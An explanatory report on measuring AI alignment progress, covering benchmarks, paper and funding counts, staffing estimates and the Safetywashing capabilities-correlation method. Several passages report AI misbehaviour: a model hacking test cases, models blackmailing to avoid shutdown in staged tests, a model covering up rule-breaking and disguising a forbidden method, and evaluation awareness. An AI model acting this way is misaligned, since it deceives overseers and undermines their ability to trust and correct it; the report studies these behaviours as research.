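# Measuring progress on AI alignment when stated concern and technical results diverge

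## What progress on alignment could mean

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. The term also covers research towards that goal. Most of this research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models increasingly work as agents that write and run software, browse the web and operate other programs with little supervision. The companies that build them say that advanced AI could do great harm, and they also publish work meant to make it safe. There are many partial signs of whether that work is succeeding, but no direct measurement.

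### Alignment, safety and capabilities

Capabilities are what a model can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Suppose a model has to fix faulty code so that it passes an automatic test. Finding the fault takes capability, but fixing it when rewriting the test would be quicker also takes alignment, because the user wants working code. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the company's models, had a habit of "hacking test cases".

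AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, and it covers misuse, security and governance as well as alignment. Safety problems therefore include a model that does what a criminal intends and a well-behaved model that a thief copies and retrains.

Greater capability can count against a model's safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests that give models comparable scores. It compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 knows more and writes more coherently, but one may still judge it worse on safety because GPT-2 could not produce a weapon design.

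### The chain from concern to risk

The hope behind alignment research is roughly that stated concern leads to resources, resources lead to research output, research output changes how models behave, and better behaviour lowers the risk in the world. An indicator such as a paper count or a test score measures one of these steps, and any progress on later steps has to be inferred.

Stated concern is the easiest link to see, because statements, pledges, open letters and survey answers are mostly public. For example, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article on the state of the field, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. But a company can sincerely warn of a danger and still put most of its staff and computing power into its next product, for fear that a rival will get there first.

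Resources are harder to see from outside, because public figures cover spending on AI safety in the wide sense and give at best an upper bound on what goes to alignment. Effort also does not reliably produce results. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, in its research on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on work they struggle to check themselves). He writes that the team made little progress on these tasks and does not really know why.

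Research output, such as papers, methods, datasets and software, is easy to count, but a method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, or no company may adopt it. Research that does reach a product can have a large effect. Anthropic added some training material designed to reduce "agentic misalignment", the tendency of models in staged scenarios to take actions such as blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Leike, the problem fell to "essentially 0" starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

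That figure describes the behaviour of models, which tests, usage logs and incident reports make partly visible. How much harm follows from a given behaviour depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for, and how much damage one failure does. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score, a measure of abusive or hateful output, need not halve the actual harm. As a partial remedy they propose weighting test results by how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

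calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

Their worked example uses an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These rates look similar, but after the weighting, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. Even the weighted estimates don't measure how bad each case would be.

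Progress on alignment could mean lower risk in the world, but nobody can observe that risk before harm occurs. Incidents provide late and incomplete evidence of it, and there are no past cases of the worst outcomes researchers fear. Risk also changes for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as a new law or a careless customer.

### Absolute progress, differential progress and sufficiency

Even if everyone agrees to look only at models' behaviour, people can mean quite different things when they say it has improved.

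Absolute progress means that models behave better than last year's. Differential progress means that safety improves more than it would from general capability gains alone. The distinction matters because a more capable model misreads fewer instructions, so some safety scores would rise even without alignment research. Presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not on purpose, is called safetywashing. Sufficiency means that a model behaves well enough for the ways people use it.

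An invented example shows how much the verdicts can differ. Last year's model did something seriously wrong in 1 out of 1,000 tasks, and this year's does so in 1 out of 2,000, which is absolute progress. As an experiment, the developer gives the new model last year's alignment training and again finds 1 failure in 2,000. The newer alignment training therefore contributed nothing, and differential progress is zero. Customers like the stronger model and give it 10 million tasks instead of 1 million, so serious failures rise from 1,000 to 5,000. If the public would tolerate about 1,000 failures at most, last year's model was barely sufficient and this year's is not. This comparison leaves out whether the tasks have also become riskier, for example by moving from drafting emails to running hospital computers.

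Evidence for absolute progress is the easiest to get, since it takes only one test and two models. The trend may not be steady. For example, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour.

Measuring differential progress means comparing what happened with what would have happened if capability had grown as much without the new alignment work. Outsiders rarely see an experiment that tests this. A rough substitute is to compare versions of one model from before and after a change in training. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, published with the model), Anthropic says that all the severe incidents it observed involved versions that predated some of its most effective training interventions. This suggests that alignment training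 helped reduce such incidents, though the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

Judging whether progress is sufficient requires a standard, and people disagree about the standard at least as much as about the models. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level society accepts from nuclear reactors. Leike has a nearer target. He wants a model that is as good as his own team at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, which could then work out how to align far more powerful systems. The same test results could fall far short of Russell's standard and come fairly close to Leike's.

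### Two directions of divergence

Stated concern and technical results can diverge in two ways. In the first, leaders warn of disaster, but researchers make little progress on the problem. Outsiders may suspect that the warnings are insincere. Progress may also be slow simply because the problem is hard, as the stalled work on tasks without clear answers suggests.

Results can also improve while concern grows, and the Mythos Preview system card is the clearest case. Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned to date "by a significant margin" on essentially every dimension it can measure, but also believes the model likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released. The company compares this with mountain guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire him for harder climbs and follow him to more dangerous places, which can more than cancel out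 the extra care. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people leave it alone for longer. The two assessments are compatible because alignment has improved in absolute terms but is still not sufficient. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reaches roughly the same conclusion about early 2026.

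Concern can also grow because people come to trust the results less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. If a test missed something important, a good score on it is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

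*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that most tests of people, and nearly all tests of AI models, measure an abstract quality indirectly, through tasks that stand in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. A mathematics exam full of long word problems has a validity problem for a child still learning the language, because a low mark may reflect weak reading rather than weak mathematics. The teacher cannot tell which from the mark alone.

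An AI benchmark may not measure what it claims to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that one accuracy score meant to measure bias ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. A single score can also mix several properties. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) concluded that no single tendency to refuse could explain the pattern of passes and failures on a benchmark of harmful requests. Two models with the same total score may therefore differ sharply on a particular danger.

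The difficulty in measuring alignment begins with defining it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half of the definitions provided were contested. Alignment benchmarks were a typical case, with targets like "harmlessness", which reasonable people define differently.

Goodhart's law is commonly stated as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about targets for the money supply, put it in more technical terms, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it.

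For example, England set its ambulance services a target of reaching 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes, and publicly shamed those that missed it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that around a third of the services had "corrected" their recorded times, and that in some records the responses clustered suspiciously at or just under 8 minutes. Many staff thought that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the patient was saved. Yet even the most dramatic corrections could have improved reported performance by at most 6%, while the gains were up to 20%, so ambulances were arriving faster even though the target had corrupted the measure.

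Goodhart's law is a reason to check a measure against something else rather than discard it. The law applies directly to alignment. In automated auditing, one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third scores the exchange. AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* quotes Leike welcoming this as the first alignment metric "to hill-climb on", which means adjusting a model repeatedly to raise its score. Hill-climbing is a sensible way to fix known faults, but it also puts the metric under the pressure that Goodhart described.

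### Why alignment is harder to score than capability

The 2023 essay *Is AI alignment on track?* asked why the field had benchmarks for capabilities and ordinary safety problems but no numerical measure of alignment. *Making progress bars for Alignment*, which announced an event for designing such tests, gave one reason, which was that too few people had tried. The organisers also invited participants to build models that scored high on a safety benchmark without having the values its designers were looking for. More people have tried since then, and more measures exist, but part of the difficulty comes from the nature of alignment itself.

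People want an aligned model to avoid certain failures in every situation it will meet. No list of passed tests establishes this, because each test shows only that the model behaved well that time. A single success can establish a capability, however, if the model solves a hard problem unaided and cannot have seen it before.

Some of the failures are very rare. With earlier versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up its own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At a rate of one in a million, a random sample of 100,000 transcripts would have about a one in ten chance of containing even one case. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, a tester would need about 3 million independent transcripts without a failure. Testers can find failures faster by constructing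 situations that make misbehaviour more likely, but then the failure rate in the test no longer matches the rate in ordinary use. The constructed situations may also not resemble those in which failures occur. Anthropic admits that it had difficulty reproducing long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred, in its automated audits, and that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally.

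Other failures are hard to see even when they occur. In one of the Mythos Preview incidents, the model used a forbidden method to get the exact answer to an estimation question, then reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. Someone grading only the submission would have had little reason to suspect anything. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

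The failures that worry researchers most may occur in systems that do not exist yet. Leike wrote in January 2026 that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people could understand what models produced. Researchers rely on that understanding when they make training data, read transcripts and judge whether a fix has worked. Once models act in ways that people can no longer follow, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He hopes change will come in small enough steps for each generation of models to help check the next. Transformer reports that Amodei thinks trouble is especially likely as systems pass from less to more powerful than humans, because the range of things they could do, including hiding their actions, then expands radically. If he is right, good results from before that point are weak evidence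 about what comes after it.

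## Counting papers, researchers and money

Researchers usually report counts of research output as percentages, such as the share of a company's publications that deal with safety. To calculate that share, they have to choose where to look for publications, define safety, classify each publication, and decide what to divide the count by. Each choice can change the result a lot.

### Where to look

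Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, asked whether three leading AI companies' reputations for safety matched what they publish. He collected 59 OpenAI blog posts going back to 2016, 86 Anthropic blog posts going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts only in 2023. The share of safety research seemed to be rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind. It had fallen steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest safety reputation of the three. Finke concluded that this reputation was mostly left over from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might not rank Anthropic ahead.

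A reader soon pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which Finke's program appeared to have skipped. The missing posts included work on lie detection and an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. Finke agreed and said he would probably have to make a second version. It's hard to say how much of Anthropic's fall is real without counting those posts.

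Academic databases have gaps too. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Their main source, the open research catalogue OpenAlex, contained no Anthropic papers. They added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but still seem to have missed the final version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the best-known alignment papers. It has about 13,000 citations, and including it would have raised their total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, 17,709 citations, by almost three quarters.

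### What to call safety

A narrow definition of the field can reduce the count to a few dozen papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a review by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes only technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. One version of the review has 80 papers in nine approaches, while another has 61 in eight for the same companies and months.

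The research gaps that the review identified are more useful than its totals. IAPS also considered companies' incentives to pursue each approach, such as improving their reputation, satisfying regulators or making their products more useful. Three approaches had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: multi-agent safety (problems that arise when several AI systems interact), safety by design, and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw). IAPS thought these might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or universities. Anthropic has since published some work on model organisms, so the review is partly out of date.

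Strauss and colleagues use a much wider definition, which covers a product's whole life and includes privacy, bias and public policy. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, and 383 of the 1,178 involved the five companies. Their main complaint is that companies do too little research on high-stakes areas such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. After they adjusted for authorship, only 67 company papers, or 4%, dealt with such areas, compared with 6% for universities. Some of the work they say is lacking, such as research on copyright, would not count as safety research under the IAPS definition.

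The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses its own broad definition, which covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, bias, explainability and alignment with human values. It leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, although privacy is one of the eight categories in the count by Strauss and colleagues. None of these totals is a count of alignment research, and the two broad ones include a lot of work that has little to do with it.

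### Sorting the items

Finke gave Gemini, Google's language model, only the title of each item and asked for the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no. Under this rule, ten posts with a 40% probability each would add nothing to the safety total, though about four of them would be about safety if those probabilities were accurate. Titles can also be a poor guide. A reader would need to know the field quite well to classify "Subliminal Learning" or "Activation Oracles", two posts on Anthropic's alignment blog.

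Strauss and colleagues sorted the papers by title and abstract in two stages. They first searched for words such as "safety", "bias", "control", "evaluation" and "testing", and about half of the 9,439 papers contained at least one. An OpenAI model then checked these papers and rejected around two thirds, which left the 1,178. If they had stopped after the keyword search, they would have reported that about half of all generative AI research concerned safety, instead of about an eighth. The high number of keyword matches isn't very surprising, since almost any machine-learning paper evaluates or tests something.

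ETO staff labelled a set of articles by hand, and the team then wrote simple rules, many of them using keywords, that tried to reproduce those labels. They kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out were about safety. They used these rules to train a classifier and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database.

Classification errors distort the count more for a rare topic like AI safety than for a common one. If 20 out of 1,000 papers are about safety, and a classifier finds all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will count about 30 safety papers. That is about 50% too many, even though the classifier labels 99% of the papers correctly. ETO tells users to treat its figures as estimates.

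Anyone counting research output also has to decide how much weight to give each item. Finke says the biggest fault of his analysis is that it counts every blog post and paper equally. Strauss and colleagues divide credit by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this measure, the six universities produced about 70% of the generative AI papers in the sample but received only about 40% of the citations. Citations measure how much attention a paper got, but they are weak evidence of whether its method works.

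### What to divide by

In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety and reliability made up 12% of academic papers and 16% of company papers after the adjustment for authorship. One table lists 255 company papers on safety and 1,272 under the label "All Generative AI". The 1,272 must exclude the safety papers, because the company total elsewhere in the study is 1,527, exactly the sum of the two. Treating 1,272 as the total would give a safety share of 20%, which is too high.

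The denominator depends on what companies choose to publish, which is the harder problem. In an invented example, a lab carries out 20 safety studies and 40 capabilities studies in year 1 and publishes all of them on its main website. In year 2 it doubles its safety work and quadruples its capabilities work, then keeps both at that level.

| Year | Safety studies done | Capabilities studies done | Safety studies counted | Capabilities studies counted | Measured safety share |
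|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 3 | 40 | 160 | 20 | 160 | 11% |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Between years 1 and 2 the lab doubles its safety work, but safety's share of its research falls from 33% to 20%. In year 3 the lab publishes half of its safety studies on a separate blog, which the researcher doing the count misses. In year 4 those studies are back on the main site, but the lab keeps 150 of its capabilities studies secret. The measured share is 20% in year 2, 11% in year 3 and 80% in year 4, while the real share is 20% in all three years.

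Several of these causes could explain Anthropic's apparent decline. Finke himself suggested that the share of safety research might not have changed, and that the people working on products such as Claude Code had become more vocal.

Another critic doubted that public data could settle the matter. This critic thought the important measure was the fraction of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, and companies publish little of their work on those models. The critic also considered the comparison unfair to DeepMind, which does a lot of scientific research it can publish freely, making its safety share look smaller. Finke replied that he would have expected companies to publish at least their successful results after six months or so. The critic answered that frontier companies rarely share research that would help improve their best models.

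The critic probably has the stronger argument. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reports that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. If companies withhold capabilities research more often than safety research, safety's share of published papers overstates its share of all their research. Finke's data also can't support a firm ranking of the three companies, because their confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

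The share of work that goes to safety is not always the right measure, even when it is known exactly. If a method for detecting when a model lies works as well on ten products as on one, the total amount of safety work matters more than its share. But if each new capability brings new failures that somebody has to find, a lab whose safety work doubles while its capabilities work quadruples is falling behind.

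### Safety's share of all AI research

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research, and that safety research grew by 312% over that period. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, estimated about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, growth of 315%, and the same 2% share. Safety research roughly quadrupled in each period, but its share hardly changed because AI research as a whole also grew.

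A rough update from newer data puts safety at just under 3% of AI research for 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author and gives this as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research in the same years, which implies about 2 million AI articles altogether. The apparent rise in safety's share may not be real, since the inputs are rounded and ETO has changed its database in the meantime.

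Growth varied by country. Output with American authors rose 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365% for China and 1,481% for India, which started from a much lower base.

Safety makes up a much larger share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences. In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three of them, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. The 2026 share is higher than ETO's 2% probably because ETO's total includes everything from medical imaging to self-driving cars, while these conferences concentrate on machine-learning methods. The difference in definitions would by itself make the team's share lower than ETO's, because the team puts fairness and most work on truthfulness in separate classes.

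In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at these conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026 the team found such a link for only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text it could get. Safety may be becoming an ordinary part of machine learning, which would be good news. Some researchers may also be describing work they would have done anyway as safety research because the topic is popular, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would struggle to tell the difference. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Only 5 are about model organisms, so someone relying on conference papers could easily miss that line of research.

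### How many researchers

In 2025, one researcher compiled a list, mostly from organisations' websites, of about 600 people working on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. For 2022, the same researcher estimated about 300 and 100 respectively.

The list covers organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, so it leaves out many people who work on safety elsewhere, particularly in universities and in China. Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 technical researchers, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. A reader from a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks of very advanced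 AI.

Company staff are even harder to count. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also notes that the column does not define a safety role. A company can use the term for jobs as different as alignment research, trying to break a model's safeguards, policy work and enforcing usage rules.

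The 2025 list counts 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, while Mentat refers to roughly 200 safety staff there. OpenAI may well have hired more people between the two counts, but most of the difference probably comes from who each count includes. The smaller number may be closer to how many people work on alignment, though the compiler had to estimate it from outside the company.

Whether 600 technical researchers is a lot also depends on how many person-years of work alignment needs, and nobody knows that with any confidence.

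### How much money

Philanthropic funding is easier to trace because many funders publish their grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the charitable funding platform Manifund and last updated in November, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. The 2025 figures total roughly $570 million, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The expected figures for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much.

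Much of that increase depends on what counts as AI safety, because two entries that also cover other work make up about two thirds of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion is its budget for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is listed at $250 million for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models, defence against biological threats and cyberattacks, and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of such grants, but it had not published a list by November.

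Several figures are defensible even for one funder in a past year. Coefficient Giving's public database shows $324.3 million in 2025 from its main AI fund. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding $85 million from Coefficient Giving's fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Its database also omits a $160 million grant that it announced in July 2026.

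Funding forecasts are even less reliable. A mid-2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million that year from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The compiler got this figure by doubling the increase over the first half of the year in a running total on Longview's website. By November the estimate had fallen to $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview had since removed. Over the same months, the estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up, rose from $30 million to $64 million.

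Money from philanthropists is also only part of the total. The bulletin does not cover what AI companies spend on their own safety teams or how much computing power those teams get. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give alignment 20% of its computing power, but the pledge does not show how much alignment work actually received.

### How good the research is

More papers and money help only if the results are reliable. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment research needs stricter standards of evidence than the rest of AI, because it tries to show that something dangerous will not happen.

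Navaie began a study that will assess at least 30 papers, and reported a pilot with the first ten. Four were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's preferences. Three covered safety evaluations and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, two covered interpretability, and one covered robustness. He checked each paper for five practices, using rules he had registered in advance.

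Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance. This was the best result, though Navaie admits the bar was low. Four reported how a system behaved in the worst case or under attack. All four came from research areas that study attacks, and none of the papers on training or interpretability reported this. Only one paper met his standard for transparency, and only one for complete reporting.

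None of the ten papers cited independent verification of its central claim, such as a replication by another team or an outside audit. Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for the share of alignment papers that cite such verification.

The interval is this wide because the pilot sampled only ten papers. If one alignment paper in five cited independent verification, each paper drawn at random would have an 80% chance of lacking it. The chance that all ten lacked it would be 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%, which is too high to rule out that rate. If half of all papers cited independent verification, the chance of finding none in ten would be about 0.1%, which is low enough to rule out that rate.

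Navaie's figure comes from the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. It keeps every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. With no cases in a sample of n papers, the observed rate is zero, and p stays in the interval as long as

p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For ten papers, the upper limit is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. If the full study looked at 30 papers and also found none, the upper limit would drop to about 11%.

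Navaie argues that even the upper limit shows that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. That's fair if "common" means most papers. But the pilot is consistent with both a field in which a quarter of papers could cite an outside check and one in which almost none could, and the first would be much better off. The pilot also rests on one person's judgement of each paper, which the full study will check with a second coder. The measure is strict, because other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them. Some of the ten papers may have been successfully replicated since and would still score zero.

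## Safety benchmarks and their overlap with general ability

Benchmark scores measure the models themselves, so they are more direct evidence about alignment than paper counts or funding. But a higher score on a safety benchmark may reflect differential progress on safety or just greater general ability.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much a safety benchmark overlaps with general ability. It ranks a group of models by general ability and again by their scores on the benchmark, then measures how closely the two rankings agree. It calls this level of agreement the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

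### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models (trained to converse and follow instructions) on 12 capability benchmarks. These covered school mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and other skills. The scores form a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

A lead of five points may be huge on one benchmark and trivial on another. To put the benchmarks on a common scale, the researchers normalised each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

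zᵢⱼ = (score of model i on benchmark j − mean of column j) / standard deviation of column j

They then used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many related measurements with a few numbers. The first principal component, PC₁, is a set of 12 weights, one for each benchmark. The method chooses weights whose squares add up to 1 and that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. Each model's total is its capabilities score:

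capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

If the benchmarks rank models similarly, the weights are similar and the score works much like an average. With two benchmarks that correlate positively, for example, both weights are about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above the mean on each scores 1.41. In the study, scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the sample average, so a score measures a model only relative to the others in the study.

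For the chat models, the first component explained 70.8% of the variance in the capability scores. This figure mostly reflects how strongly the 12 benchmarks correlate. If every pair of b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would explain (1 + (b − 1)r) / b of the variance. The average correlation was 67.5%, which gives 70.2% for 12 benchmarks. The rest of the variance comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular things, such as mathematics.

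The last step is to compare the capabilities scores with a safety benchmark, which the researchers first arranged so that a higher score always meant safer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which depends only on the order of the models. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented models with scores on an invented truthfulness test:

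| Model | Capabilities score | Rank | Truthfulness score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 1 | 81 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 2 | 84 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 62 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | −1.9 | 4 | 66 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | −4.5 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80% in Ren and colleagues' notation. Only the order of the scores affects the result, so Model E could score 61 instead of 40 and ρ would still be 80%.

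Now suppose the same models score 40, 48, 37, 55 and 61 on a test of whether they resist agreeing with a user who is wrong. Their ranks are 4, 3, 5, 2 and 1. The squared differences add up to 34 and ρ is −0.7, so the weaker models mostly do better on this test.

### Results for the chat models of 2024

The study included Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and other open models available in mid-2024. These models are now far out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

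| Benchmark | What earns a model a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Choosing the truth over popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers in 80 conversations that a grading model rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
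| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventures without doing harm | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

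Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low, and pointed out that even mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at only 81.5%. The 12 capability benchmarks are a closer comparison. Their correlations with the capabilities score ranged from 61.5% to 89.7%, and most were above 80%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA had similar correlations.

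To check whether the results depended on the 12 benchmarks chosen for the capabilities score, the researchers also compared the safety benchmarks with the computing power used to train 21 of the models. They usually estimated this as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). The correlations were similar to those with the capabilities score, for example 79.8% for MT-Bench and 81.6% for ETHICS.

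GPQA is in the list because its questions, which are too hard for most people to check, were meant to help with research on scalable oversight. But a model's own GPQA score only measures how many science questions it answers correctly. The correlation shows that this score is a poor measure of progress on oversight, but it doesn't show whether supervisors in an experiment have become better at spotting wrong answers.

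A negative correlation means the more capable models in the sample tended to get worse safety scores. Stronger models were more likely to be sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Chat training, which rewards answers that people like, probably isn't the whole explanation, because the correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) for base models, which have not gone through that training. For MACHIAVELLI the correlation was also clearly negative, but scores varied little between models, so the stronger models were not necessarily much worse.

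WMDP's correlation with general ability is negative almost by definition. It's a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Ren and colleagues inverted the scoring so that correct answers lowered the score. They rightly concluded that it isn't prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the score just by making a model more capable. But the score still follows general ability more closely than TruthfulQA's does, though in the opposite direction.

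### The choice of metric

The same property can appear closely tied to ability or nearly independent of it, depending on how researchers score it. One example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. About 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Another is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at each confidence level. Lower is better for both, so Ren and colleagues reversed them before calculating correlations.

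They found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the figure for RMS calibration error was only 20.1%. (These are correlations with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capabilities score.) The reason is that the Brier score also rewards accuracy. If c is the model's confidence in its chosen answer and p is how often such answers are correct, then

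Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model that is always 80% confident but right 90% of the time has worse calibration but a better Brier score, 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. A company that reported only Brier scores could present the second model as better calibrated.

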